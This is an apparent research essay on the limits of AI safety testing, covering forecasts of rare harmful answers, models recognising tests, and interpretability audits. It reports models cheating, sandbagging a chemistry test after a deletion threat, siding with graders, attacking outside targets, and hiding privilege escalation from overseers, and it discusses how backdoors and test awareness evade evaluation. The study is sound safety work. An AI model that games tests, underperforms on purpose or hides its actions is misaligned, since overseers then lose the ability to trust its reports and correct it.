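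A model can answer the same request in different ways. It might refuse 999 times and give a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by measuring the chance of a harmful answer, which they call the request's "elicitation probability". A tester who samples one reply per request may see only refusals, but the probabilities show which requests were most likely to produce a harmful answer. This is more direct than using near-crashes to study fatal car crashes, because near-crashes may have different causes, while an elicitation probability is the chance of the harmful answer itself.

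The researchers then estimate how high this probability will be for the most dangerous requests in a much larger set. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the highest values in large samples. They first turn each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Q(n) is the score that only one request in n exceeds. For many kinds of data, the highest scores follow a pattern called a Gumbel distribution, which implies a straight line for large n:

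ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then solve the equation for a larger n and turn the result back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)). Each tenfold increase in n therefore moves ln p towards zero by the same proportion.

Suppose that one test request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 2.7 for the most dangerous request in 10,000 and 1.8 for the most dangerous in 100,000. That last request would produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, yet a developer who tested 1,000 requests, with one reply to each, would probably have seen no harmful answers.

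Many small probabilities can add up to a large risk, as they can over the steps of an agent's task. The researchers therefore also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each request once.

### How accurate is the extrapolation?

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several versions of Anthropic's Claude were to give a particular harmful answer or a key word from it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results for the larger set. For comparison, they also fitted a simpler curve, called log-normal, to all the scores instead of only the highest:

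| What they forecast | Larger set | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, simpler curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most dangerous request | 10,000 to 90,000 requests | About 50-fold | About 230-fold |
| Share of requests above a chosen danger level | Up to 100,000 requests | About 6-fold | About 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 10,000 to 500,000 requests | About 20-fold | About 330-fold |

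A minority of very large misses inflates these averages, including the 50-fold error. For the most dangerous request, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method was too optimistic 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler curve, and its forecasts improved with larger tests. In a smaller experiment that counted useful instructions in any wording, the average error was about 1.5-fold.

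Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour over at most about a thousand times as many requests as they tested. They think the trend can be extended to billions of requests, but they have not checked this. To stay within the tested ratio, a developer forecasting for a billion requests would need to test about a million.

A fit to ten points is also sensitive to which requests are in the test. More importantly, the test requests and the larger set came from the same source, so the fitted line provides no evidence about kinds of request missing from the test. The method can forecast the effect of many more people trying the same kinds of attack, but not the effect of somebody inventing a better one.

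### New abilities and new uses

Deployment simulation is best at supporting comparative claims, such as that a new model lies about its tools more often than the old one in the same conversations. It can also support a rough estimate of how often a known and fairly common behaviour occurs in ordinary chat, if the developer allows for an occasional large error. Extreme-value forecasts can show whether a failure that never appeared in testing is likely to appear at a larger scale. They are accurate enough to justify delaying a release, but usually not to show that a risk is below a strict limit.

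Both methods rely on the new model receiving the same kinds of request as the old one. That can change when the new model is more capable, because people may use it for different tasks. Someone who used the old model to write short programs may give the new one access to a company's servers, and no earlier conversation shows what it will do there. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such a jump in capability. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this statistically, as traffic simulators do with dangerous drivers. Even then, they say, the method would miss dangers that old conversations don't bring out.

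New products cause the same problem. In late September 2026, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. The 54,218 coding tasks are a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it runs all day on other kinds of work. OpenAI warns that even for coding, the tasks don't directly measure safety outside the company.

A change of task can matter far more than a change of model. Monitors flagged severe actions by Astra in 0.06% of the simulated coding tasks. UK AISI gave the same model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. A forecast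 from ordinary coding tasks did not indicate a rate as high as 12%, though that rate may not apply to real systems because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated.

No matter how many tasks it includes, a simulation that continues one employee's coding task at a time also can't reproduce a situation like the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents worked together.

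Developers can collect more relevant data through a small beta test, as Jones and colleagues suggest, and base the next forecast on it. This should help with new products, but the testers will be using the model before anyone has a forecast for their kind of use.

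## What can tests show if a model acts differently when tested?

Tests can underestimate risk when a dangerous condition is rare in the tests but common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. A customer in a snowy region drives through snow on nearly every trip, so a low failure rate in the tests is a poor guide to that customer's risk.

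A forecast can also fail because the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so researchers have to measure the effect on behaviour separately.

Once engineers know a car must handle snow, they can test it in snow. Extra tests help much less with a model that recognises tests, because it may recognise the new ones too.

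### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen sold cars that behaved differently when tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in nearly 500,000 diesel cars that detected official emissions tests, using signs such as steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's measurements were accurate, but repeating the test would have given the same misleading result.

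Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The software didn't recognise this as a test, so it ran the engine as it did for customers.

People at Volkswagen designed cars to behave differently when tested, so investigators could look for the code and for whoever had ordered it. An AI model can develop this kind of behavior without anyone intending it. Developers train models in artificial situations with automatic scoring, and a model may learn to behave differently in situations that resemble those, without there being any line of code for investigators to find.

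### What clean tests leave open

Srivastava calculates how wrong a tester's estimate of a model's harm can be when the dangerous condition, or "trigger", rarely appears in the tests. In the calculation, two models give identical outputs unless the trigger is present. With the trigger, the unsafe model does more harm than the safe one, by an amount L on a scale from 0 to 1. The trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of inputs in use. The tester sees only outputs, and runs m random tests on one of the models to estimate its average harm in use.

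1. Each test misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so all m tests miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. If they all miss it, the two models have behaved identically. A tester who considers both equally likely can only guess which one it is, and will be wrong half the time.
3. The models' average harm in use differs by δL. An estimate that falls on the wrong side of the midpoint is therefore off by at least δL/2.
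4. Multiplying these together gives an expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ for at least one of the two models, whatever method the tester uses.

Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million test inputs but in one in ten inputs after deployment, and that the unsafe model always fails when the trigger appears (L = 1). The chance that 100,000 tests all miss the trigger is about 90.5%. The expected error is then at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023.

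That is a large error, because the tester is trying to distinguish a harm of 0 from a harm of 0.1. By the 3/n rule, 100,000 clean tests support a failure rate below 3 in 100,000 under test conditions, but the unsafe model would fail more than 3,000 times as often in use.

The tester would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once. If the model detects every test, ε is zero and the minimum error stays at 0.025 however many tests the tester runs.

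### When testers choose the inputs

Real testers can choose their inputs, for example by looking for snow or trying requests that have caused trouble before. Srivastava therefore considers a tester who picks each input after seeing the previous results, and a model whose triggers are scattered at random among all possible inputs. No choice is then better than any other, and m tests find a trigger with probability at most mε.

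The minimum error in this case is (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the same numbers, it is about 0.0000002, roughly 100,000 times smaller than before. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so they can't hide much risk.

Srivastava's argument that a model can hide a large risk from such a tester requires a secret cryptographic key. Someone who holds the key can produce inputs that trigger the dangerous behavior, while a tester without it has practically no chance of finding one. This resembles a deliberately planted backdoor. The argument depends on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography, and it assumes that the tester cannot run the model's hidden check separately.

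These theorems describe the worst models that fit the assumptions, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that ordinary training produces such models. The assumption that the two models behave identically without the trigger is particularly strong. A real model that treats tests specially may behave detectably differently during them, for example by writing about the test in its reasoning. A tester may also have good reason to think the unsafe model is unlikely. A tester who is 99% sure that the model is the safe one can estimate zero harm and be wrong by only 0.001 on average. That confidence has to come from outside the tests, for example from knowing how the developer trained the model or, as Srivastava also shows, from a sufficiently accurate way to read its internals.

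### Do models act on their suspicions?

Models can often recognise tests. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The classifiers separated test prompts from real ones and labelled current safety tests as tests.

How often a model mentions a test is a poor measure of how often it recognises one. When UK AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but its ability to identify tests when asked went up. Published accounts disagree about the size of that increase. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 12.5% to 45.5%, while *Evaluation Awareness*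 (O'Brien) reports one from 72% to 80%. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models.

Researchers can vary a model's awareness of a test by steering, which means finding a pattern of internal activity associated with tests and strengthening or weakening it while the model works. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steered several open models on harmful tasks. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a simpler method, adding a line to a task on which Claude models tend to cheat to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

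| Model | Misbehaviour | Left alone | Pushed towards "this is a test" | Pushed away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Carries out a harmful task | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Distill-Qwen | Carries out a harmful task | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 | Carries out a harmful task | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheats | 34% | 7% | Not tried |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Cheats | 57% | 53% | Not tried |

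Qwen3 and Fable 5.2 would look safer than they are in tests that they recognise, which is the usual worry. QwQ and Distill-Qwen did more harm when steering made them more aware of a test, perhaps because they treated the task as only an exercise. All three open models (Qwen3, QwQ and Distill-Qwen) were also much more likely to carry out a harmful task when it was presented as hypothetical. An obviously artificial test can therefore overstate the danger of one model and understate that of another.

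A model may also misbehave in a test because it thinks the researchers want it to. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained to be more flattering became better at noticing signs of a test. Steering an open model towards flattery also raised its awareness of tests about as much as steering it towards scheming did. These results make the explanation plausible, but they concern awareness of tests and don't establish why a given model misbehaves.

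Each method has weaknesses. Steering can change more than the belief researchers are targeting, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that strong steering eventually produces empty or garbled answers. The added line identified the test as a benchmark and described what it measured, so it may also have reminded Fable 5.2 to behave. peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work and the comparison covers a single task. On a different coding task with a weak automatic scorer, Fable 5.2 cheated without any such prompting, which suggests it was more careful mainly where the opportunity to cheat was obvious.

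### What Anthropic's own tests found

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic identified internal features that had become stronger during alignment training, several of which related to fake or suspicious content. When it suppressed some of these, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Part of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on noticing that the situations were fake.

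Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to a summary, also called *Evaluation Awareness*, of the model's system card, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it more willing to help people misuse it and to follow harmful standing instructions. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. This is moderately reassuring about the behaviours that worry safety researchers most, but tests of misuse probably understated the risk.

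Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes more varied behaviour in transcripts that monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. Researchers examined these transcripts with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. In some, the model appeared to recognise a test, did not mention it, and behaved well. In others, it appeared to know that the test was about refusing a harmful request, but complied with the request. Because the researchers started from flagged transcripts, these cases show that the model can behave in these ways, but not how often it does.

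*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures Anthropic published for the next model, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, an automated judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much. The objection is fair because readers need this information to know in which direction to correct the audit's results.

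### Failing on purpose

Tests of dangerous abilities have a different problem, because a model can hide an ability by failing on purpose. O'Brien describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo Research gave to OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. The test included a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail. The planted threat makes this test very different from ordinary use, but the result shows that a model can fail on purpose without being told to protect itself.

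A high score is much harder to fake than a low one, unless the model has seen the answers or cheated. If a model can tell it is being tested, evidence that it can break into a network therefore remains fairly strong, while evidence that it can't becomes weaker. Safety cases that rely on a model's inability to cause harm depend on this weaker evidence. Anthropic looked for deliberate failure in 800 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Mythos 5.1 and saw no sign of it that would have affected the results. But an automated grader judged the transcripts by what the model wrote and did, so it could have missed a model that failed convincingly.

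### Models that side with their grader

A model can do well in tests for the wrong reason even if it never considers whether it is being tested. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's attempts, and the model may learn to aim for whatever it thinks the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by making the model believe that the grader and the developers disagree.

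The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For the other, they swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training:

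| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases and often stated this choice in its written reasoning. The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On coding habits that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the model also generally sided with the grader more often as training progressed, while its preferences among other authorities changed little.

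Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They also found that training an open model to cheat on its tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

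The measurements apply only to the kinds of task in the experiments, and the late version of o3 is not the one that OpenAI released. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which probably explains why both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than before. But that effect is too small to explain the contrast in the late version.

These results make Srivastava's pair of indistinguishable models more realistic. The trigger here is any situation in which the grader and the developer want different things, and ordinary tests may contain very few of those. If developers train against each failure, the model may just learn what graders want in the situations where it failed. The results don't show what the model would do with no grader present, as is usual once an agent works alone.

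### Would more realistic tests solve it?

One remedy is to make tests so similar to real use that the model can't tell them apart. In Srivastava's terms, this raises ε towards δ. If a trigger appears in one in ten inputs both in use and in tests, 30 tests give a better than 95% chance of encountering it, compared with the 3 million needed in the earlier example. OpenAI's replayed chats come close to this, since GPT-5.2 judged them to be tests no more often than it did real conversations.

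Realism is harder to achieve in tests of rare and dangerous situations. Testing whether a model would blackmail someone or help with a murder requires an invented story. Anthropic chose not to report full results from such tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that this awareness depended more on whether the task itself was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own situation eliminated the awareness, even in capable models. Testers can therefore improve a scenario by giving the model a task that someone would really want done.

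Models that are used to realistic tests may also start to mistake real situations for tests. Anthropic now measures how often its models take seriously harmful actions after concluding that their surroundings aren't real. Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less often than Mythos 5. Improving the tests alone is unlikely to remove the danger easily, because a model that can't distinguish tests from real use may still take real use for a test.

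### Recognising a test and behaving the same

The other reply is that recognizing a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks for this and allows the model to say that it suspects a test. Fable 5.1's cheating rate hardly changed when peralice told it about the benchmark. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and others in which adding statements about a test to a model's reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on its answers.

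Other evidence points the other way. A study by the interpretability company Goodfire and UK AISI, which Bharadwaj summarises, found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their safety scores. Removing these mentions from a model's reasoning may also leave the behaviour in place. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models that researchers had trained to write a certain kind of code annotation more often in tests. After the researchers removed every detected mention of a test from the reasoning, the difference between tests and ordinary use was still 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in a smaller one. These models were deliberately trained to behave differently in tests, so the sizes don't carry over to other models. Still, a small effect from editing a model's reasoning is weak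 evidence that recognising a test has a small effect.

The size of the effect varies between models and behaviours, so a developer has to measure it for each release. The simplest way is to run the same tasks with and without signs of a test and publish the misbehaviour rate for each. This works well for frequent misbehaviour, such as Fable 5.2's cheating. But if a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, detecting even a fivefold difference takes more than 100,000 runs under each condition.

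A model could also recognise the comparison. In examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, models told that the grader and the user wanted different things treated this as a trap, and one decided to side with the user because it expected graders to reward that. Evaluators can avoid announcing the conflict by changing the model's beliefs through training, but this requires permission to retrain the model, which outside evaluators rarely have.

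## What does looking inside the model add?

Two models can behave identically in every test and still differ in their training data, the reasoning they write before answering, and the calculations that produce the answer. An inspector who can examine these may find a difference that no test has revealed.

### Training data and written reasoning

Training data is the easiest to examine because most of it is text that an inspector can search with another AI model's help. Lamerton and Roger (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026) found planted examples this way in the training data of models with a secret loyalty. Testers who examined the models' outputs found nothing unless they knew whom the models favoured.

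Finding an example like this shows that the model practised the behaviour, which is a good reason to test whether it learned it. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the behaviour. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied sided with its grader after reinforcement learning, and a habit like that could come from thousands of ordinary scored tasks, with no bad example to find.

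Written reasoning can show why a model did something, and researchers can edit it to see how the model's behaviour changes. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment with o3. The model took covert actions 13.2% of the time, and 24.2% of the time after researchers removed the passages in which it suspected it was being tested. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. These results support the view that suspicion affected behaviour in those tasks. Researchers could not have established this from the outputs alone.

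Models may be writing down less of the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An inspector who reads only the written reasoning will miss more of how the model solves a problem.

### Probes

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes through a series of layers. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. To build one for lying, researchers collect activations from honest and dishonest answers, label them, and train the classifier to separate the two. The probe takes little compute to run, so they can then use it on a very large number of new answers. Probes are the internal method best suited to claims about how often a model does something, because each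 probe gives a yes or no, or a score, and researchers can count its mistakes on labelled examples.

A probe picks up whatever separates its training examples, so if most of the dishonest examples are sales pitches, it may detect sales pitches rather than dishonesty. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie-detecting probes on four open language models. Access to a first hidden layer was crucial, but further layers mattered much less. More access didn't always help the probes detect kinds of lies that were missing from their training data. An error rate measured on familiar kinds of lies may therefore be wrong for new kinds.

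### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only what its builders trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a more open-ended tool made of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the original activation.

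Anthropic uses these tools in audits before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of the model's activations characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. An inspector could have seen the deletion in the records, but the records alone might not have provided this lead about the model's apparent motive.

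A description of an activation is only a lead, because the basic training method does not reward descriptions for being true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested one publicly released pair, using the reconstructing copy in place of a human reader. Each activation's own description fitted it better than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then wrote rival descriptions that differed from the original by a single false claim. The original fitted better only 60.2% of the time in a sample of 35, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the result is consistent with guessing. These claims were also easy to check against the conversation, which a reader cannot do with a claim about the model's intentions.

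The same problem affects evidence that a model secretly recognises a test. Researchers usually support that interpretation by steering the internal state and watching the behaviour change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that steering a state that represents "this prompt looks artificial", or even benchmark formatting, would have the same effect. The experiment can show that the state affects behaviour without showing that it is a belief about being tested.

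Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. None of their improvements helped much in telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Answering that requires knowing what the model would have done without the hint, and the activations may hold little information about this. Inspectors face a similar problem whenever they want to predict behaviour in untested situations.

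### The hidden-objective audit

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded and to conceal that it was doing so. They then ran a blind audit, in which four teams that did not know the model's objective tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that success depended on access: a team with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

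Lamerton and Roger report that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while asking the model never worked under realistic conditions. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into many separate features, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them.

The audit is good evidence that access helps, but only one team failed, and the audit doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave AI investigators the tool that turns activations into text. On an automated benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, they outperformed the comparison methods and could succeed without the training data. So internal access can be enough, at least for a planted objective.

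### What AuditBench found

*AuditBench* tests auditing methods on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and usually had one further tool:

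| Extra tool | Reads or changes activations? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text outside the chat format, from many prompts that a helper model writes | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| The investigator supplies the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | No | 51.6% |
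| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't use activations. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools did slightly worse on average than chatting alone.

The internal tools' weak results were partly the investigator's fault. In models that cheat on coding tests, a sparse autoencoder pointed clearly to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the investigator detected a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, up from one without it. A better investigator could probably get more out of the internal tools, but this one found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs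 by supplying the first words of the model's answers instead.

False alarms need as much attention as detections. *AuditBench*'s score doesn't penalise them, since an investigator can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Some tools produce false alarms. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator. Lamerton and Roger did audit clean models. When their automated auditor knew exactly what to look for, it got disloyal-looking behaviour from the smallest clean model in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the version that had the secret loyalty.

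### What an unsuccessful search proves

If an inspector finds a mechanism, switches it off and sees the bad behaviour disappear, that is strong evidence that the mechanism exists and contributes to the behaviour. Looking inside the model can also show that a reassuring test result was misleading. Developers sometimes train a model to forget hazardous knowledge and then confirm that it no longer answers questions about it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines individual neurons in models that had supposedly forgotten facts about cyberattacks. Most of the forgetting methods it tests appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A safety case that relied on such a model's poor test scores would then underestimate what the model can do.

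An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* points out that an inspector who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed one. How reassuring the search is depends on how often it detects such mechanisms when they are present.

Suppose that, before the search, an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. The search detects such behaviours 58% of the time, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%:

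(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045

If a model starts with a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance only to about 8% when the detection rate is 22%, the average across tools for *AuditBench*'s hardest group of models. False alarms weaken positive results. If a search that detects the behaviour 58% of the time also flags a fifth of models without it, a flagged model has only about a 24% chance of having the behaviour.

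Repeating a search with the same tool helps less than it would if the searches were independent, because the tool misses some behaviours nearly every time. Detection rates may also be lower for real models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours instilled by narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than behaviours that develop gradually during ordinary training.

### Estimating risk with an imperfect probe

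Srivastava's limits apply to testers who see only a model's outputs. In the same paper, testers can measure the risk again if they have a probe that detects the model's internal response to the dangerous condition. The probe can make mistakes, as long as the testers know how often it makes them.

Let p be the share of real inputs that put the model in the dangerous state. The probe's sensitivity is the share of those inputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of the other inputs it correctly leaves alone. The share it flags overall is then

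q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − (1 − specificity)) / γ, where γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Srivastava calls γ the probe's quality, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, γ is 0.8. If such a probe flags 10.8% of real inputs, the dangerous state occurs in (0.108 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 1% of all real inputs, although more than nine in ten flags are false alarms.

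To turn this into an estimate of average harm, the tester also needs to know how much harm the model does in each state. Srivastava gives a sample size for the whole calculation:

m ≥ (18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

Here r is the largest error the tester will tolerate, on a harm scale from 0 to 1, and η is the accepted chance of exceeding it. For the probe above, limiting the error to 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million samples from real use and the same number from tests.

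The formula is unreliable as printed because its derivation contains an error. One step corrects the harm estimates for the probe's mistakes but leaves out how often the probe flags an input. If the model in the example always does harm in the dangerous state and never otherwise, the printed correction puts the harm in that state at about 0.09 instead of 1.

The estimate of p doesn't depend on this step. By the inequality Srivastava uses, about 29,000 samples are enough to estimate p to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Each occurrence of the dangerous state can add at most 1 to the harm, so the extra risk from that state is at most p.

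Even this sounder part requires the tester to know the probe's error rates very accurately, which is hard. If the specificity in the example were really 89%, the same calculation would put p at about 2.2%, more than twice its true value. Measuring specificity that accurately takes many examples in which researchers already know the model's internal state. They have such examples for behaviours they planted themselves, but not for deception that arose unnoticed.

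The tester also needs samples from real use, which a new product doesn't have. A developer replacing an existing chatbot can use conversations with the old one, as OpenAI does. But the developer could also run the new model on those samples and measure its harm directly. That would take only about 18,000 samples for the same precision, so much of the improvement comes from the samples rather than the probe. The probe is most useful when harm doesn't show in the output, for example when a model writes code with a flaw that may go unnoticed for a year.

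### Proofs about networks

Mathematical proof can support a worst-case claim, but only about a property that somebody can state exactly. For a network that recognises road signs, a verifier might start with one photograph of a stop sign and let every pixel vary within a small range. Layer by layer, it then calculates the range of values each neuron could produce from the ranges of its inputs. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 0.9. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no change within the allowed range can make the network misread that photograph.

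The proof covers infinitely many images, which no amount of testing could, but they are all near-copies of one photograph. It doesn't cover the same sign from another angle or half hidden by a branch. The calculated ranges also tend to widen with each layer, so on a large network the verifier often can't prove the property even when it holds.

For an agent, the harder problem is stating what to prove. A proof needs a mathematical property, such as "the output stays below 0.9 for these inputs", and nobody knows how to write "the agent never deceives its user" as one. Proofs are more practical for the ordinary software around an agent, such as a program that rejects any payment above a limit.

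### Anthropic lowers its aim

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team investigates incidents and builds monitors for misbehaviour that models don't mention in their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

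Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The judgement is credible because the team has full access to its own models and has reason to favour its own methods. It also fits the results above, in which internal tools often find useful information but also often miss or misdescribe it.

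### Should outside testers get the same access?

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have a model's unedited reasoning and its activations, permission to retrain it, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks for parity, so if a developer's own testers can suppress a model's awareness of tests, outside testers should be able to as well, unless the developer shows that they don't need to. Its best example is from Anthropic, which found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases with Mythos Preview, while the model mentioned a test in only 0.8%. An outsider who read only the reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

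Apollo Research would itself benefit from this access, as it would from its proposal for assessments during training. *AuditBench* also suggests that access to activations should not be the first priority. Its three best tools needed only more control over how the model receives and continues text than an ordinary chat window allows, which developers could grant without revealing anything about the model's internals.

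The value of deeper access also depends on the task. When Goyal and colleagues estimated whether small classifiers treated two groups equally, more queries and larger probes mattered more than internal access. But internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real response for its response to a different input, a kind of manipulation that outside auditors exist partly to catch.

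Apollo Research's most convincing demand is for parity, meaning that when a developer cites an internal experiment as a reason to release a model, someone independent should be able to repeat it. The developer can run the tools itself, as with tests on unfinished models, and Apollo Research suggests isolated environments for sensitive work.

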